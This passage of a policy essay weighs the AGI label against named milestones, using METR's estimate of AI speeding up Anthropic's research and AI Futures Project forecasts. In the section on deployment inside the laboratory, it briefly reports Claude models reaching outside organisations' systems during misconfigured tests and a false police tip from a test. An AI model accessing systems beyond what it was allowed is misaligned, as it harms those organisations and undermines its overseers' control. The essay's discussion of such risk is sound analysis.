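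Capability also influences deployment. Suppose the insurance company now drafts 10,000 letters. The original model makes about ten serious mistakes, the employee catches nine, and one reaches a customer. The company then buys a model that makes two, and decides that it no longer needs the employee, so both mistakes reach customers. The new model makes a fifth as many mistakes, but customers receive twice as many bad letters. Someone would miss this if they studied only the error rate or assumed that the amount of checking would stay the same as models improved.

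For some harms, monitoring how people use a system gives warning too late. METR lists help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control among the severe risks of AGI, and notes that systems short of AGI could pose them to a lesser degree. Such risks don't depend on the average user. If ten million people could use a model and one in a million tried to make a biological weapon with it, ten people would be trying. Even if nine failed, the tenth could do more damage than all the refund errors in the shop example.

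A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it after discovering a problem. Once the developer has published the model's weights, other people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it, and the developer cannot recall it. Before publication there is no record of public use, so the decision whether to publish has to rest largely on tests of what the model can do.

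Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that release is still a human choice, which is their point about power. But people can't make that choice well without knowing what the model can do. The argument that deployment matters more than the label is therefore a reason for regulators to test for dangerous abilities before deployment rather than wait for harm to appear.

### Deployment inside the laboratory

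The most important use of a model may also take place inside the company that built it, where the public cannot see it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an internal test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet.

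Companies also use their models to develop better ones. METR spent 11 weeks studying how this affected progress at Anthropic, using internal data and employee interviews. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR examined a combined score from many tests, most of which had clear goals and checkable answers. Before about October 2025, the company's models gained roughly 15 points a year on this score. Afterwards they gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as many. METR's margin of error for that ratio ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

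METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It also concluded that growth in training computation could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence. Although an independent organisation investigated, outsiders therefore cannot check an important step in the argument.

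Internal use challenges the diffusion view because few of the usual delays apply. An AI company doesn't have to persuade customers to adopt its agents or train a cautious workforce to use them, and it can test much of the agents' work on its own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor list other limits, including the cost of computation, the need for real-world data, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. They wrote in 2025 that AI already automated a significant part of AI research, and they doubted that more automation could speed it up without limit. METR's estimate of a doubling is compatible with that, since it is a limited increase.

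They also admitted that they could be wrong. If AI systems could keep improving their successors, some effects might arrive suddenly, so they called for early warning systems to detect this. They added that definitions of AGI would not help, because a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or could be close to improving itself without being AGI.

### AGI as a shared warning

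The best defence of the label may be that it lets people discuss a large change before they know its details. Governments often need years to hire experts, pass laws and negotiate treaties. A minister can ask officials to plan for machines that do most jobs without first deciding whether "most" means 60 or 90 percent.

METR's briefing acknowledges that definitions of AGI vary, chooses one, and then explains possible effects on jobs, science and security. Todd worries that calling existing systems AGI weakens warnings about AGI, because people may conclude that it wasn't such a big deal. Todd wants the term to keep referring to something that could cause explosive economic growth or leave people without control over their future.

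The term "AGI" can also distort policy. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in many debates about AI's effects on society. If legislators believe that a machine able to solve most problems is only a year or two away, current complaints about AI may seem too small to act on. Krafft and colleagues similarly worried that definitions comparing AI with people drew attention toward future systems.

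Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on what officials do with the idea. A government that uses AGI as a planning scenario can revise it as evidence comes in, but one that waits for AGI before acting may miss changes already under way. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, gives education as an example. Bauschard thinks GPT-6 Astra falls short of AGI, but argues that a system can undermine the assumptions behind schooling without satisfying every philosopher's definition. A teacher who sets essays as homework needs to know whether pupils can get a machine to write them, even if that machine can't manage a factory.

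### Naming the ability instead

A compromise is to drop the general label and name the abilities that would matter most. Todd recommends this, and the AI Futures Project does it in its forecasts. One of its milestones is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

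This definition has clear advantages over AGI. It covers only the ability that could speed up the development of everything else, not whether the system can cook, write a novel or understand a film. People who disagree about what general intelligence means can still forecast the same event.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect an SAR to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. If AI accounts for 80 percent of an extra 0.9 in the pace of progress, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72), which agrees with the group's own estimate. In August, the forecasters' models had all put the chance of so large an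 effect by November below 4 percent.

The group tried several ways of estimating the date:

| Method | When it predicts an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

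The methods are not independent, so their agreement means less than it seems to. The second depends on a company's account of its own work, and the last assumes that METR's estimate is right. Lifland and colleagues also wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The forecast is a serious reason to prepare for an SAR in 2027, but much weaker evidence for any particular month.

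A narrow definition at least makes such changes easier to interpret. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for another milestone, the Automated Coder, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the milestone stayed the same, the earlier date reflects a change in what Kokotajlo expected AI to do. When someone's AGI forecast changes, a reader first has to check whether the definition has also changed.

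However, an ability can still be hard to measure after it has been named. The group originally predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive from the length of coding tasks that models could complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear what length would correspond to the milestone, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers, but programmers may overestimate their own gains.

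The milestones also depend on a choice that no company is likely to face, between having only human researchers and having only AI. A company might also keep some people for legal reasons even if they added nothing to the research. Regulators would need something they could check instead, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without help, or how quickly a company's models improve. The companies hold most of this information, so a law would have to make them report it and give someone the right to audit the reports.

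A fixed milestone can also come too late to serve as a warning. If METR is roughly right, AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably in late 2026, before anyone had built an SAR. Several warning levels, each based on reported measurements, would work better than a single warning issued when human researchers become unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the world suddenly, while the AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down because it fears that AI will. Both have reason to support this kind of monitoring, and they wouldn't need to agree on a definition of AGI first.

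Knowing a model's specific abilities gives regulators only part of what they need. A list of dangerous abilities might include designing weapons, breaking into computer networks and automating AI research, but probably not filling in web forms. Preventing another false tip like the one in Philadelphia requires rules about what a model may do on real websites and how quickly someone must notice when it breaks those rules.
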